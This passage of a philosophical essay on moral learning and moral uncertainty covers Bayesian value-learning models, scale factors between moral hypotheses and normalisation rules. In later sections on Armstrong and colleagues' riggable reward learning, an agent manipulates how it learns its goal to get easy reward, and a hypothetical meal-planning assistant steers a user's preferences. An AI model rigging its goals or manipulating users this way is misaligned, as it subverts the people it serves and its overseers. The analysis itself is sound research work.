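Reward is also limited evidence about moral questions. It may be evidence of what someone values, but the question in the meat example is whether animals matter. A commenter on the follow-up post describes a child whose friends have a puritan work ethic and who learns to feel good about dutiful work. With different parents, the same child might have learned to feel good about solving puzzles. Similarly, someone who grew up around people who ate meat without questioning it may feel no discomfort about eating it, but this lack of discomfort is better evidence about their upbringing than about animals.

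Some values may not show up in rewards. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. Her feelings and choices are secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz argues that part of her old values survives in how she divides up her options.

### Learning from other people's choices

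Children learn much of their morality by watching others. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model this as Bayesian inference about how much weight other people give to one another's welfare. In their model, person i's utility in a situation is:

U_i = (1 − γ_i) × R_i + γ_i × Σ α_ij × R_j

R_i is i's own welfare, and the sum runs over everyone else. The number γ_i, between 0 and 1, measures how much i cares about others in general, and α_ij measures how much i cares about person j in particular.

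A child can't learn a separate α for every person they may ever meet. So the model builds each one from a few principles:

α_ij = φ_ij + Σ w_p × f_p(i, j)

Here f_p is 1 if principle p applies to the two people and 0 if it doesn't, and w_p is the weight i gives to that principle. The principles cover kin, members of one's own group, all people, people with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. A sixth weight, for oneself, sets γ. The term φ_ij stands for personal feelings, such as love, that the principles don't explain.

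Suppose Ana gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.1 to her group and 0.1 to all people. She can give up 4 units of welfare so that someone else gains 12. If that person is her brother, the weights on kin, group and all people apply, so α is 0.5 and helping scores −0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 1. If the person is a stranger from another group, only the weight on all people applies, so α is 0.1 and helping scores −1.4. Doing nothing scores 0. The model allows for noise, so people usually but not always choose the option with the higher score. At one noise level, Ana would help her brother 73% of the time and the stranger 20% of the time.

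The learner infers the weights from such choices. The inference is hierarchical, meaning the learner estimates each person's weights together with the average weights of that person's group. A few observations of some members therefore help it estimate the weights of a member it has never seen. In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, the learner mostly saw its relatives and its own group. It quickly inferred their weights but was still very uncertain about the other group's.

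So far the learner has only found out what other people value. To explain how it forms its own values, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two meta-preferences. One is to have weights close to those of the people it cares about. Suppose a child cares three times as much about their mother as about a neighbour. If the mother gives all people a weight of 0.1 and the neighbour gives them 0.5, the child settles on 0.2. The new weights may lead the child to care about more people, and so to learn from them too.

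The other meta-preference is for principles that fit one's feelings. Suppose a learner gives outsiders a weight of 0.1, knows ten of them, and falls in love with one, which adds 0.6 to how much the learner cares about that person. The model then sets the weight for outsiders to 0.16, the value that minimizes the total squared difference between the weight and how much the learner cares about each of the ten. The learner now cares slightly more about the other nine, for whom they have no special feelings. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a runaway slave, conflicts with the racial attitudes he grew up with.

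They then simulated many generations that began with a strong preference for kin and their own group. In each generation, some people formed an attachment to a random person. When 5% did so, values hardly changed. With 15%, concern for everyone eventually became dominant, and with 25% it did so within three generations. When people mostly formed attachments to those they already met often, this change took about ten generations even at 25%. Without the preference for fitting principles to feelings, values hardly changed, whatever the percentage. These results show how the model behaves, and the researchers call their choice of priors provisional.

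The Bayesian part of the model estimates the weights in other people's minds. A child who is wrong about what their mother values can find out from her next choice. But the child adopts her values because they care about her, not because her choices are evidence that she is right. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that the same process lets a saint widen people's sympathies and a demagogue narrow them. Getting a moral prior from this model would require the further assumption that the people we love tend to be right about morality.

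The preference for fitting principles to feelings deals directly with inconsistency, but it doesn't determine which side of a conflict is mistaken. In the paper's example, a homophobic father learns that his son is gay. He could reduce the conflict by coming to care more about gay people in general, making an exception for his son, or loving his son less. The simulations allow only the weights to change, so they can reduce the conflict only by changing the father's principles.

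### Experiments on moral influence

In experiments, people treat how others behave as relevant to what is right. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, told participants how common various behaviours were. Across six studies with 2,671 people, participants changed their moral beliefs in response.

People also learn from the consequences of their decisions. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026) describes four experiments in which participants came to rely more on whichever strategy, such as following rules or weighing costs and benefits, had led to morally better consequences "in their view". The participants were therefore testing strategies against a moral standard they already had, and the consequences could not have shown that the standard was wrong.

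A change in someone's choices might not reflect a change in their values, though. Calcott and Cushman (2025), in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, gave people information about others' moral judgements and compared two models of its effect. In the decision-biasing model, the information temporarily shifts a person's choices without changing their values. In the value-shaping model, it changes the values themselves. The value-shaping model fitted better because it could explain why the changes in choices lasted.

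Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, reached a different conclusion about cheating. Their 32 participants saw a die roll and reported it, and a false report always paid €2 to €8 more than a true one. After 50 rounds alone, they played two longer blocks in which they also predicted whether members of a group had cheated. One group was mostly honest and the other mostly dishonest. The participants didn't know that both groups were computer simulations.

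Participants cheated in 55% of rounds at first, in 70% while they were learning about the dishonest group, and in 60% while learning about the honest one. Only the increase with the dishonest group was statistically significant.

Benistant and colleagues compared four explanations. As a simplified example, suppose someone values each extra euro at 0.2 and puts a fixed moral penalty of 1 on cheating. Cheating for an extra €4 then scores 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so they lean towards honesty. Under a preference shift, the dishonest group would change the 0.2 and the 1. Under a valuation bias, those numbers stay the same, but the thought that others would cheat adds, say, 0.4 to the score, so they lean towards cheating. Each of these two explanations had a fixed version and one in which the group's influence changed as participants learned about the group. The valuation bias that changed with learning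 fitted best, with a probability of about 0.9 that it described more participants than any of the other three.

This doesn't flatly contradict Calcott and Cushman. A valuation bias does change how attractive cheating seems, so it affects more than the final choice. Cheating in private for money is also a different task from judging other people's dilemmas. But even a lasting change of values isn't necessarily a response to evidence, since simple conformity could last just as long.

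The cheating results offer a way to check. If someone takes widespread cheating as evidence that cheating is acceptable, Bayes' rule requires them to take widespread honesty as evidence that it isn't. The honest group should therefore have made participants cheat less, but participants cheated about as often as before. They can't have expected honesty all along, because they had cheated more than half the time themselves, and in the model that best explained their predictions, people start by assuming that others are like them. Thirteen participants said afterwards that their beliefs about the morality of cheating in the game had changed, but they had cheated no more or less than the eighteen who reported no change.

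## Comparing the stakes of different moral hypotheses

Two diners who both think it 1/3 likely that animals matter can order different meals. The one who thinks three times as much is at stake if animals matter orders the salad, while the one who thinks the stakes are equal orders the burger. They disagree about the scale factor, so evidence that changes only the probability won't resolve their disagreement.

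With n moral hypotheses, n − 1 scale factors remain free once the unit is chosen, and the probabilities don't determine any of them.

### Why the hypotheses don't supply the numbers

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to give money away. The winner thinks it 40% likely that they should do as much good as possible and 60% likely that they owe more to their family. On the first view, giving to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving to family scores 10. On the second, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The charity's expected score is 424 and the family's is 40. But dividing the first view's scores by 100 leaves its ranking of every gamble unchanged, and the expected scores become 28 for the charity and about 36 for the family.

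Using something that both views agree on as a common unit does not always work. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) shows how it can fail for utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse-off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty, who are the same age, nine more years of life each. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so we could try treating "one woman saved" as equally important under both.

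The exchange rate between utilitarian and prioritarian units depends on whose lives we use to set it. Suppose saving a woman gives her 9 more years of life, which the utilitarian values at 9 units, while the prioritarian values a life by the square root of its length. If she is 16, saving her is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If she is 64, saving her is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian units (the book rounds this to 18).

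Even defenders of the expected-value approach accept this limit. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue for maximising expected choiceworthiness only when the theories' scores are comparable. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

### Asking the person

The LessWrong writer who proposed the 2013 model thought that scale factors were simply further preferences. A plain ranking doesn't determine which risks someone would take, so ordinary utility functions need more information. Similarly, a person who is unsure about morality needs preferences about which moral risks to take. One way to find them is to ask when two options would be equally good.

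If a diner is indifferent between the salad and the burger when the probability that animals matter is p, then the scale factor for that hypothesis is (1 − p)/p. Indifference at 1/4 gives a factor of 3, and indifference at 1/10 gives 9. With n hypotheses, n − 1 independent judgements of this kind determine all the relative scale factors.

Inconsistent people may give too many answers rather than too few. Take the official with three drug plans, who scores the best plan on each value 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. Set the scale factor for lives to 1, and suppose the official makes two judgements:

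- Plans A and B would be equally good if lives and fairness were each 50% likely to be what matters. A is better by 0.5 on lives and B by 1 on fairness, so fairness has a scale factor of 1/2.
- Plans A and C would be equally good if lives and promises were each 50% likely. A is better by 1 on lives and C by 0.5 on promises, so promises have a scale factor of 2.

These answers imply that, when only fairness and promises are in question, the official should find B and C equally good if fairness is 8/9 likely. If the official says 1/2 instead, no set of scale factors fits all three answers. Ten hypotheses allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and nine suitable answers determine the other 36. So the method requires people to be consistent about moral risk, although the model was meant to help people whose moral views are inconsistent.

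Other people may have no answers at all. One reader of the 2013 post thought the writer was dodging the question of how to compare stakes, since someone may have a probability for each moral theory and no idea how their stakes compare. The writer replied that someone with no preference can use any scale, and that anyone uneasy about an arbitrary scale must have a preference. But the unease might only show that they think there is a right answer and don't know it. The writer later accepted that people often don't know what they want the scale factors to be.

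In Makins's more careful version of this approach, a person asks how much they would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. The answers all measure one person's desires, so they are already on one scale. This question also works for moral views that contain no numbers. The Ten Commandments don't specify how much worse one sin is than another, but someone can imagine that lying is forbidden and consider how much they would still want to lie to spare a friend's feelings.

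The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that desires under different suppositions can't be compared, because a supposition is the standpoint from which someone evaluates things and not part of what they evaluate. Makins replies that people make such comparisons all the time, such as when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. People also compare probabilities under different suppositions, such as the chance of rain in London if it rains in Leeds and the chance of tuberculosis after a positive test.

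Makins's version also reduces swamping, in which an unlikely theory determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. For example, a theory with a probability of 1% and a scale factor of 1,000 outweighs one with a probability of 99% and a factor of 1. On Makins's account, a person need not care a thousand times as much just because a theory assigns stakes that large.

This freedom creates a problem for a model of moral learning. Makins lets desires mix morality with self-interest, because the aim is to help people pursue whatever ends they have. A diner who would want the burger even if animals mattered will therefore order it however likely they think it is that animals matter, even if they become certain. That may describe some people accurately, but the expected score then no longer measures what they think is right.

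### Giving each hypothesis an equal say

If the person can't supply the scale factors, a general rule might. In the following example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories are equally likely and score three options. The last three columns give the average score under different ways of combining them:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Numbers as written | Ranks only | Equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
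| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 5 |

If the numbers are used as written, C wins, but only because Theory 2 happens to use bigger ones. The "ranks only" column uses the Borda rule from voting theory, which scores an option by how many others it beats. It produces a three-way tie because it ignores how close B is to the best option under both theories. The last column follows the philosopher Ted Lockhart, who proposed treating the best options under each theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad. This divides Theory 2's scores by 10, and B wins.

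Lockhart defended the rule as fair competition between theories, like an election in which every vote counts equally. MacAskill and colleagues keep the aim of giving equally likely theories equal influence, but argue that equal ranges don't achieve it. They propose equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean.

For example, a donor might be choosing between ten charities, five at home and five abroad. On one hypothesis, only the malaria charity, which works abroad, does any good, so it scores 1 and the rest score 0. On the other, the home charities score 1 and the foreign ones score 0. The range of scores is the same on both hypotheses, but of the 45 possible pairs of charities, only 9 have different scores on the malaria hypothesis, compared with 25 on the home hypothesis.

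The variances are 0.09 and 0.25. To make both equal to 1, we divide each hypothesis's scores by the square root of its variance, 0.3 or 0.5. The malaria charity's lead over the others is then 3.33 on the malaria hypothesis, and each home charity's lead over the foreign ones is 2 on the home hypothesis. If we square the gap in every pair and add up the results, the total is 100 for both hypotheses (9 × 3.33² and 25 × 2²). At even odds, the malaria charity scores 1.67 and a home charity 1.0, whereas they would have tied if we had equalized the ranges instead.

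MacAskill and colleagues argue that there are two ways to make "equal say" precise, and that equal variance is the only rule that satisfies either. They recommend equal variance for theories whose stakes can't be compared, and don't think that rules like Lockhart's show how the stakes actually compare. Their position is therefore narrower than the claim that every scale factor follows from a formula.

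A normalisation rule can give the wrong answer for someone who has views about the stakes. When there are only two meals, equalising either the ranges or the variances makes the stakes the same under each hypothesis, so the diner must be indifferent when animals are 50% likely to matter. A diner who is really indifferent at 25% can't express this. The LessWrong writer objected to normalisation rules for this reason in 2013. Any such rule is equivalent to a set of indifference judgements that the person may disagree with.

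Applying the rule only to the options on the menu causes another problem. Suppose a diner thinks it 60% likely that animals matter. With equal ranges, the salad beats the burger by 0.6 to 0.4. Now the restaurant adds a whole roast pig. If animals don't matter, the pig is as good as the burger. If they do, it is ten times as far below the salad as the burger is. To keep the ranges equal, the rule shrinks the gap between burger and salad to 0.1 on the hypothesis that animals matter. The burger now beats the salad by 0.94 to 0.6, so adding an option the diner would never choose has changed which meal they order.

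MacAskill and colleagues also consider normalising over all possible decisions, which would keep the scale factors the same from one menu to the next. But the scale factors would then depend on how much weight each possible option gets in the variance, and someone would have to choose those weights.

The appeal to fairness is also weaker than it sounds. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, whose criticism MacAskill and colleagues discuss, points out that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. Giving hypotheses an equal say makes sense when they stand for groups of citizens, each with a claim to influence a decision, but it is less clear why one person should give their own moral guesses equal influence.

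### When the scale factor is uncertain

The LessWrong writer hoped that people who were unsure of a scale factor could use its average. A reader showed that this doesn't work, because the result depends on which factor is set to 1. Suppose k₂ is equally likely to be twice k₁ or half of k₁. If we set k₁ to 1, the average of k₂ is 1.25. If we set k₂ to 1 instead, the average of k₁ is 1.25.

Let k₁ be the scale factor if animals matter and k₂ the scale factor if they don't, with each hypothesis 50% likely. Setting k₁ to 1 gives the burger an expected value of 0.625 and the salad 0.5, while setting k₂ to 1 reverses these values. Because the diner's uncertainty is symmetrical, their choice depends only on which scale factor is set to 1.

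Setting one scale factor to 1 is harmless when the ratio between the two is known. But the diner has two possible utility functions over the extended outcome space, one for each possible ratio, and each has its own arbitrary scale. Setting k₁ to 1 in both functions assumes that the stakes if animals matter are the same size whichever ratio is right. Setting k₂ to 1 in both assumes the same about the stakes if animals don't matter. The two assumptions can't both be true, because the ratio would then be the same in both functions.

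To average the two utility functions, the diner needs another scale factor between them. If the diner is uncertain about that factor too, they need another, and so on. The reader described the result as an infinite tower of uncertain parameters.

Another reader suggested the geometric mean, which multiplies the two possible values and takes the square root. It gives √(2 × 1/2) = 1 whichever factor sets the unit, so the diner's choice would be a tie. But this consistency isn't enough to justify using it. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of having a scale factor of 1 and a 50% chance of having one a million times smaller. The geometric mean is 1/1,000, so the hypothesis would get very little weight despite the 50% chance that a lot is at stake.

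A fixed common unit would make ordinary averaging work. Suppose the diner is sure that a day of toothache is equally bad whatever the truth about animals, and can measure all the other stakes in days of toothache:

| | k₁ (animals matter) | k₂ (animals don't matter) |
|---|---|---|
| If k₂ is twice k₁ | 3 | 6 |
| If k₁ is twice k₂ | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4 |

The diner can now divide both averages by 3.5 or by 4, and the ratio stays at 7 to 8. At even odds the burger is slightly better. The diner has to average first and choose the unit afterwards. But the assumption that toothache is equally bad in every case is itself a comparison between moral hypotheses, so the diner has to justify it some other way.

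### Doing without moral theories

In "Normative Uncertainty without Theories" (2020), Jennifer Carr tries to avoid comparisons between theories by leaving theories out. Aboodi explains in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022) that Carr's agent still chooses the option with the highest expected value, but assigns probabilities to more limited moral hypotheses.

Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a fish's suffering is as bad as a human's and 50% likely that it is a hundredth as bad. If human suffering counts as 1, the fish's suffering has an expected badness of 0.505. The person can use this figure to weigh the harm of a fishing trip against a human interest without asking whether utilitarianism is true.

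Aboodi argues that this doesn't solve the problem of justifying comparisons of value, because the problem was never specific to theories. In the fish example, if the fish's suffering is fixed at 1, the human's is either 1 or 100, with an average of 50.5. That makes a fish's suffering about a fiftieth as important as a human's, rather than about half as important, as in the first calculation. Most people would prefer to keep human suffering fixed, perhaps because they know from experience how bad it is. That is a sensible reason for choosing a particular comparison, but Carr's method was supposed to make such reasons unnecessary. Aboodi also argues that people can still use Carr's method in practice.

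In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) proves that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under reasonable and minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that any theory of choice under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results.

The arithmetic of the meat example is still meaningful. Its two hypotheses have definite utilities and the diner supplies the scale factor, so the expected score is a definite number. But the 2013 model was meant to cover all possible moral theories, and Côté's results are a reason to doubt that a method that works for two convenient hypotheses will extend that far.

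### Probabilities that depend on the action

In all these examples, the probability of a moral hypothesis was the same for every action. Szabo and Modgil let it vary, as in their case of a firefighting robot that can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. They call the weight on a moral theory its "credence", which mostly represents the share of people who favour the theory. Surveys measure these shares with simplified dilemmas, so Szabo and Modgil want to adjust the credences when a theory is less reliable in a real situation. For instance, a rule against vehicles in a park is a poor guide when an ambulance needs to get in.

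For each theory and each action, they choose a reliability number above 0 and no higher than 1. One of their methods multiplies the original credence in the theory by this number, then rescales the results so that the credences for each action add up to 1.

In one version of the example, the robot has very little computing power. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which judges it by rules where they exist and otherwise by consequences. The robot has a rule about saving lives, which covers the patient but not the insulin. Two-level utilitarianism therefore gets a reliability of 1 for saving the patient. Every other judgement needs a difficult calculation and gets a reliability of 0.1.

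| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Score under act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Score under two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Expected score | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank saving the insulin higher, but the robot saves the patient. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the combined ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a wide class of methods can violate this principle, including maximising expected choiceworthiness with either of the two adjustment rules they propose.

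They defend the result by comparing it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in four of the six largest departments, largely because more of them applied to the most selective departments. A made-up example shows a complete reversal. Suppose an easy department admits 80% of women and 70% of men, and a hard one admits 30% of women and 20% of men. If 20 women apply to the easy department and 80 to the hard one, 40 women get in. If 80 men apply to the easy department and 20 to the hard one, 60 men get in. In the robot example, the theories correspond to the departments, the two actions to women and men, and the credences to the shares of applicants.

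The robot's result also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both scores under two-level utilitarianism, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0. The theory's ranking of gambles does not change, but saving the insulin now has an expected score of 1 and saving the patient has 0, so the robot saves the insulin.

In the 2013 model, a change like this can't affect the decision, because the offsets cancel. Once each action has its own credences, the offsets no longer cancel, so to compare the theories someone has to choose scale factors and also decide which level of goodness under one theory equals which level under another. Admission rates don't have this problem, because in every department a rate of zero means that nobody was admitted.

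## When a change of values counts as learning

The reader of *Utility Quilting* who doubted that an observer could tell moral learning from inconsistency went further and argued that if nobody can tell the two apart from the outside, there is no difference between them, because a utility function is only a model of behaviour.

The father who starts losing to his daughter at chess shows why that step is premature. Someone who heard the daughter mention her homework could have predicted the switch, and could also have predicted that he would have played on without the homework. The difference therefore lies in what the change depends on. But an observer can't hear a moral insight the way they can hear a remark about homework.

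### Expected future credence

The post's writer did expect someone who is updating to make fewer large changes of mind as time goes on. That follows from a property of Bayesian updating. A credence is a degree of belief, and someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect their credence to move in a particular direction. Before hearing the argument about meat, the diner thinks it 20% likely that animals matter. There is a 36% chance that the argument will convince them, which would take them to 1/3, and a 64% chance that it won't, which would take them down to 1/8. The average of the two is where they started:

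0.36 × 1/3 + 0.64 × 1/8 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20

This gives a test for learning. A person's current credence should equal the credence they expect to have later. Suppose the diner has a ticket for a talk by a gifted speaker and expects to leave with a credence of 50% whatever the speaker says. If the speaker's success is evidence about animals, the diner can use it now and should already be at 50%. If it isn't, the talk will change their mind through something other than evidence.

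The test also limits how much a person's views should swing. If we square each change in a person's credence and add up the squares, the expected total for someone who updates by Bayes' rule from an initial credence p is at most p × (1 − p), however many arguments they hear. Starting from 20%, the limit is 0.16. A single swing from 20% to 80% adds 0.36, and the swing back adds another 0.36. One person might make such swings by chance, but if a large group that started at 20% averaged well over 0.16, either their expectations about arguments were badly wrong or they weren't updating by Bayes' rule. So an observer who can ask people for their credences has some evidence, although not from a single change of mind.

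Passing the test doesn't prove that someone has learned anything. Suppose a pill has a 20% chance of making the diner certain that animals matter and an 80% chance of making them certain that animals don't. The diner's expected credence after taking it is still 20%, but the result doesn't depend on whether animals matter.

### Steering what one learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the mathematics for both problems. They consider an agent that learns its reward function, the numerical goal it pursues, while it is already pursuing it. A learning process takes the complete history of what the agent did and saw, and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. They define two properties that such a process can have:

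- It is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected result. At any point, the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities they will have at the end, is the same whatever the agent does next.
- It is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's probabilities are Bayesian estimates based on those facts.

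In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies this equation, where R is a reward function, h is the complete history and the sum runs over every possible environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can affect what it sees, and so what it believes about the environment, but they don't affect which reward function goes with which environment.

Their running example is a child who is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who ends up wanting to be a banker gets a reward of 10, and one who ends up wanting to be a doctor gets 1. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents:

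| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

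If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career. The child will even give up reward to control the answer. Suppose the child can earn 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either. Asking her then brings 9 and asking the father brings 1, so the child asks the mother. Yet asking the father would have been better under both the banker reward function (10 against 9) and the doctor reward function (1 against 0).

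Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such a loss under some relabeling of the reward functions.

When the parents answer independently, the child can't change the odds of either answer by choosing whom to ask, but the choice still matters whenever the parents disagree. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child becomes certain of whichever career the chosen parent names. If the right career were a fact about this family, both answers would have to be right, even though they conflict.

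A chess example shows how an agent can exploit this. A coin toss decides whether the agent will play white and want white to win, or play black and want black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The father also loses a game of chess on purpose, but he does it because of something he heard, whereas the agent arranged to have a goal that was easy to reach.

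Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is true only in a weaker sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, so an agent would behave identically under the two.

For the child whose parents answer independently, the substitute makes the correct goal 3/2 × banker − 1/2 × doctor if both parents would say "banker", the reverse if both would say "doctor", and half of each if they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of those two goals is exactly the banker goal. But the negative weight on "doctor" implies that medicine is bad when both parents favour banking, which nobody believes. A similar substitute for a moral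 question might need moral hypotheses that nobody holds, so being unriggable is too weak a standard for moral learning.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child as an agent on a small grid, where every step cost 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one:

- When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked over to ask her anyway, because only the act of asking would make banking its goal. It scored 9.5, against 9.9 for an agent that went straight to the money.
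- When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them. It stayed officially undecided and took the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9. By the correct reward function, it scored −0.1.
- When the parents answered independently, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard. An agent that walked to the mother averaged 5.0.

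The agent that avoided both parents resembles a diner who won't watch a film about slaughterhouses because they know it would make them vegetarian. If the diner thinks the film would convince them with good evidence, they should be convinced already. If they think it would mislead them, they can watch it and discount what it shows.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to something the agent can't affect. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if its goal were instead the one that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. Similarly, a person could aim at the view they would have reached if they had read the best work on both sides before knowing which meal they wanted. But someone has to settle the procedure in advance, and people revise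 their standards of moral evidence as they go. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

The 2013 model is uninfluenceable because it assumes that actions do not change the moral facts and that people update by Bayes' rule. These assumptions do not show that an actual change of view fits the model.

### Replacement, development and refinement

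Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that people's values really do change, and describes three ways this happens. In value replacement, a new value displaces an old one on the same issue. Anna, for example, becomes a vegetarian after changing her view of animals' moral standing. In value development, someone adds a value without giving one up, as when Bob comes to value compassion as well as courage. In value refinement, an existing value becomes more detailed. Clara, who thought honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, comes to think it also forbids misleading people with true statements.

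Anna's case could also be learning. To find out, we would need to know what she would have preferred before the change if she had been certain that animals matter. Suppose she says at the start that she would switch from burger to salad once it was more than 25% likely that animals matter. If she later gives the same threshold but has moved from 20% to 33%, only her belief has changed. If her belief is still 20% but her threshold has dropped to 10%, the scale factor has risen from 3 to 9, and her utility function over the extended outcome space is a new one. (She might have been unsure of the scale factor and learned about that, but then her earlier answers should have reflected the uncertainty.)

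For Ammann, a change of values is genuine only if it could have gone another way. Otherwise, a value the person already held in latent form has unfolded. Clara, for example, might instead have come to think about white lies, or about whether people are honest from virtue or from duty. Similarly, a child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a powerful state can keep the peace. Ammann argues that saying one of these views was there all along adds an unobservable entity to the theory without helping anyone predict which view the child will adopt.

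Learning can also go more than one way, because different evidence leads to different beliefs. The test is whether the possible endpoints are estimates of the same thing. The pacifist and the defender of the state may both be estimating whether violence is ever justified, in which case at least one of them is wrong. But neither view can be a better or worse estimate of what the child valued at six if nothing about the child settled it. There can therefore be a fixed variable for what is right even when there is none for what a person will come to value.

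One objection is that only shallow values change, to serve deeper ones that stay the same. Someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates loses interest when the chocolates run out. Garry, who has come to love poetry, may just have found a new source of pleasure. Ammann accepts that some values are harder to change than others, but not that this makes them all fixed. The box is an easy case for the expected-credence test because the person has learned a fact about its contents. Garry's case depends on whether he would have given up poetry for any equally pleasant activity.

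The test applies to beliefs, so aspiration, an idea Ammann takes from the philosopher Agnes Callard, isn't necessarily a counterexample. Someone who can't yet appreciate haute cuisine may work at it because they hope to value it later. They expect their values to move in one direction, and nobody would call this manipulation. But they may already believe that fine food is worth appreciating, and expect only their ability to enjoy it to change. They would fail the test if they expected to become more confident that fine food was worthwhile just because they had spent so much money on it.

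### AI systems that shape preferences

An AI system that helps people get what they want may also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that most work on AI alignment wrongly treats preferences as fixed targets, when people partly construct them through interaction. They review evidence from several fields. For example, after people choose between two options, they tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. People's preferences can also differ depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them, so measuring a preference may help to form it.

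Suppose a meal-planning assistant is designed to find out whether a user will, on reflection, object to eating meat. The user has no settled view. The chance that the user will object to meat six months later is 70% if the assistant starts with lentil recipes and 30% if it starts with burgers. Suppose also that meat eaters are easier to please. An assistant that treats the user's eventual view as the correct answer will start with burgers and count the result as a discovery, even though there was no fact at the start about which view the user would reach. The learning process is riggable, as in the example of the child and the parents.

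Whether animals matter doesn't depend on recipes, so the user can still treat that question as fixed, but they now have worse evidence about it. If they feel comfortable about meat after six months of burgers, the recipes may explain the feeling, just as an automatic aversion to insects explained the disgust of the diner who ate ant larvae. To allow for this, the user has to know how the assistant chose the recipes. Kanwal and Tran's evidence is stronger for some preferences than for others. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and describe abstract values as relatively persistent, although these too shift between generations.

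Kanwal and Tran propose that designers treat alignment as a problem of control, in which a system's influence on people's preferences has to stay within limits. The resulting changes should be coherent, grounded in good information, acceptable to the person on reflection and free of manipulation. Kanwal and Tran accept some deliberate shaping. Moral education shapes what children want, and public health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less. A parent who teaches kindness chooses stories for their effect, as the assistant chooses burgers. We can therefore use the definition of riggable learning to identify steering, but telling good steering from bad takes a further moral judgement, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to learn their moral views from the process.

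### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The 2013 model assumes that a change of moral belief can produce a change of preference. The philosopher David Lewis argued in papers from 1988 and 1996 that one simple version of this idea contradicts Bayesian updating. He was defending the view, which goes back to David Hume, that beliefs and desires are separate states and that no belief about what is good rationally requires a matching desire.

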